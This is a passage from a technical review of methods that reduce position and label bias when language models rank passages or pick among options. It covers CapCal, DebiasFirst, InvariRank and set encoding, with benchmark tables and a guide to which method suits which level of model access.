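CapCal, by Lv and colleagues, replaces those runs with a single extra prompt. The extra prompt contains the same query and the same passage numbers, but every passage consists of the words "This is a placeholder". Since the passages are identical, any preference for "1" over "5" must come from the number or the place. CapCal subtracts this preference from the probabilities for the real passages:

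score(i) = P(i | real passages) − α × (P(i | empty passages) − 1/n)

Here n is the number of passages still to be ranked. The factor α grows with the model's uncertainty, so the correction is stronger when the model has no clear favourite.

An invented example with four passages and α = 0.5 shows the effect:

| Passage | Real passages | Empty passages | Excess over 0.25 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
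| 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.345 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.130 |

Passage 1 led only because of its number or place, and passage 2 now comes first.

The smallest model benefited most. These are average nDCG@10 scores for Qwen3-0.6B, a 2025 model with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Test sets | No correction | Ten shuffled rankings | CapCal |
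|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of web searches | 49.9 | 53.8 | 54.9 |
| Five specialised sets | 29.7 | 30.7 | 35.6 |

CapCal beat the ten shuffled rankings on nine of the ten sets. Lv and colleagues claim gains of more than ten points, but their main results show only one gain that large, on a set where the score rose from 11.0 to 24.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose by 0.2 points on web searches and 2.1 on the specialised sets. CapCal made that model's rankings slightly worse on two of the web-search sets. With Qwen3-8B, CapCal and the ten shuffled rankings were about equally good. A larger model may have less bias to remove, which would make an imperfect correction more likely to do harm.

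The wording of the placeholder matters more than Lv and colleagues suggest. They tried eight versions, including blank spaces and random text, and concluded that all of them helped. But on one of the five web-search sets, six of the eight lowered the score.

CapCal assumes that a preference measured on empty passages also applies to real ones, which is similar to PriDe's assumption. It removes label bias and position bias together, and it also helped when the passages were labelled with letters instead of numbers. It needs access to probabilities, so it can't be used with services that return only text. It could work on an unlabelled list if the model replies with list numbers, but not if it replies with titles, because an empty entry has no title.

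### Training a ranker on balanced lists

An evaluator who can train the model may be able to prevent some of the bias. In the usual training data, relevant passages are mostly near the top of the list, so a model can learn to favour passages because they come early. DebiasFirst, the method in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, addresses this problem.

DebiasFirst corrects for position bias in two ways. It shuffles each training list, divides it into groups and rotates the groups, so that every passage appears in many parts of the list. It also gives more weight to rare movements from a place in the prompt to a rank in the output. To find the rare ones, the researchers had an existing ranker sort 30,000 shuffled lists of 20 passages, then counted how often a passage moved from each place to each rank. Because the lists were shuffled, an unbiased ranker would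 have produced all of these movements about equally often.

Training then divides each passage's contribution by how often the ranker moved passages from the same place to first rank. If the ranker put passages from place 1 first five times as often as passages from place 20, a training example with the best passage in place 20 would count five times as much as a similar one with the best passage in place 1.

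The researchers trained versions of Zephyr, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, with and without each part. These are average nDCG@10 scores over ten sets of searches:

| Training method | Search engine's order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffling of the training lists | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Balanced places | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Weighting by frequency | 52.5 | 51.9 |
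| Balanced places and weighting (DebiasFirst) | 52.4 | 52.0 |

Ordinary shuffling brought most of the improvement. Balancing and weighting each added about two points when the order was random. Combining them added almost nothing more, so the simpler balanced lists may be enough.

DebiasFirst was more robust to passage order, but it did worse than the older RankZephyr when the relevant passage was in one of the first three places. This matters for search results, where the best passage is often near the top, although DebiasFirst still had a higher average than RankZephyr when passages were in the search engine's order.

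Training took about seven hours on four graphics processors, and ranking afterwards takes no more computation than before. Merging several shuffled rankings still improved DebiasFirst's results a little, so some sensitivity to order remained. The researchers tested only windows of 20 passages. The model ranked passages by their identifiers, and the researchers didn't vary these identifiers separately from the passages' positions, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from a weaker label bias. Training lists without labels could be balanced in the same way.

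### Changing the model so that order cannot enter

InvariRank, from *One Pass, Any Order*, changes how the model processes the items so that their order doesn't affect their scores. An attention mask lets the model process each item using the instructions, the user's history and the item's own text, but not the other items. All items also start at the same encoded position. Each item's score is the average log-probability of its tokens. A program sorts the items by score, so the model doesn't write a label.

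The researchers fine-tuned two models to rank 25 films or books, once with InvariRank and once with normal attention. The table gives nDCG@10 first, then the agreement between rankings of the same items in different orders, as Kendall's tau:

| Model and items | Normal attention | InvariRank |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 84.9, 0.89 | 81.7, 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 41.1, 0.78 | 38.7, 0.98 |
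| Mistral 7B, films | 87.0, 0.88 | 85.2, 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 46.2, 0.74 | 41.7, 0.98 |

InvariRank made the rankings almost independent of input order but lowered their quality by about two to five points. Rounding errors, which Cheng and colleagues found in a similar experiment, may explain why tau was not exactly 1. Most of the effect came from the mask. For Llama on films, tau was 0.92 with the mask alone and 0.54 with shared positions alone.

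The loss of quality probably comes from the mask, which stops the model from comparing the items with one another. Each score depends only on the user and one item, as if each item were in a separate prompt. People without access to the model's internals can do something similar by asking for a rating of each search result separately. This removes any influence of order but requires one short prompt per result. The ratings may contain many ties, and they can't account for one result repeating or contradicting another.

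*Set encoding*, the method of Kinder and colleagues, also combines a mask with shared positions, but the model reads all the items before it writes its answer. The model can therefore compare them as it writes, without extra prompts. Set encoding works with bullet points and full-text answers, so it can remove both biases from an unlabelled list.

Without further training, the method has odd side effects. When asked to name all three items in a set of an apple, a potato and a tomato, Llama 3 8B replied that there was only one item, the potato. Kinder and colleagues also left out 6.5% of the MMLU questions, because options such as "A and B" or "all of the above" make no sense in a set without labels or order.

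Accuracy fell more on questions that required combining information from at least two documents, where set encoding lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 45% to 17%. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably, to 47% with set encoding and 53% without. Unlike set encoding, PINE lets the model use information from the other documents when it processes each one, but it is much slower.

### Matching the method to the list

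The methods in each column of the table require more access than those in the column before it, and anyone with that access can also use the methods in earlier columns. The entries for unlabelled lists assume that the model replies with a title or other text from the item, unless they mention numbers.

| | Text replies only | Access to probabilities | Access to the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
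| Lettered question | Replace the letters with dashes, ask for the full text and take a vote over rotations | Average over rotations, or use PriDe for a large set of similar questions | Set encoding, with bullet points instead of letters |
| Numbered ranking | Merge the rankings of several shuffled lists | CapCal, especially for small models | DebiasFirst if the labels must stay, InvariRank if they can go |
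| Unlabelled list | Take a vote over rotations, or rate each item separately | Average the probabilities of the titles over rotations; if the reply is a number, PriDe or CapCal may work but lack tests | Set encoding for a single choice, InvariRank for a ranking |
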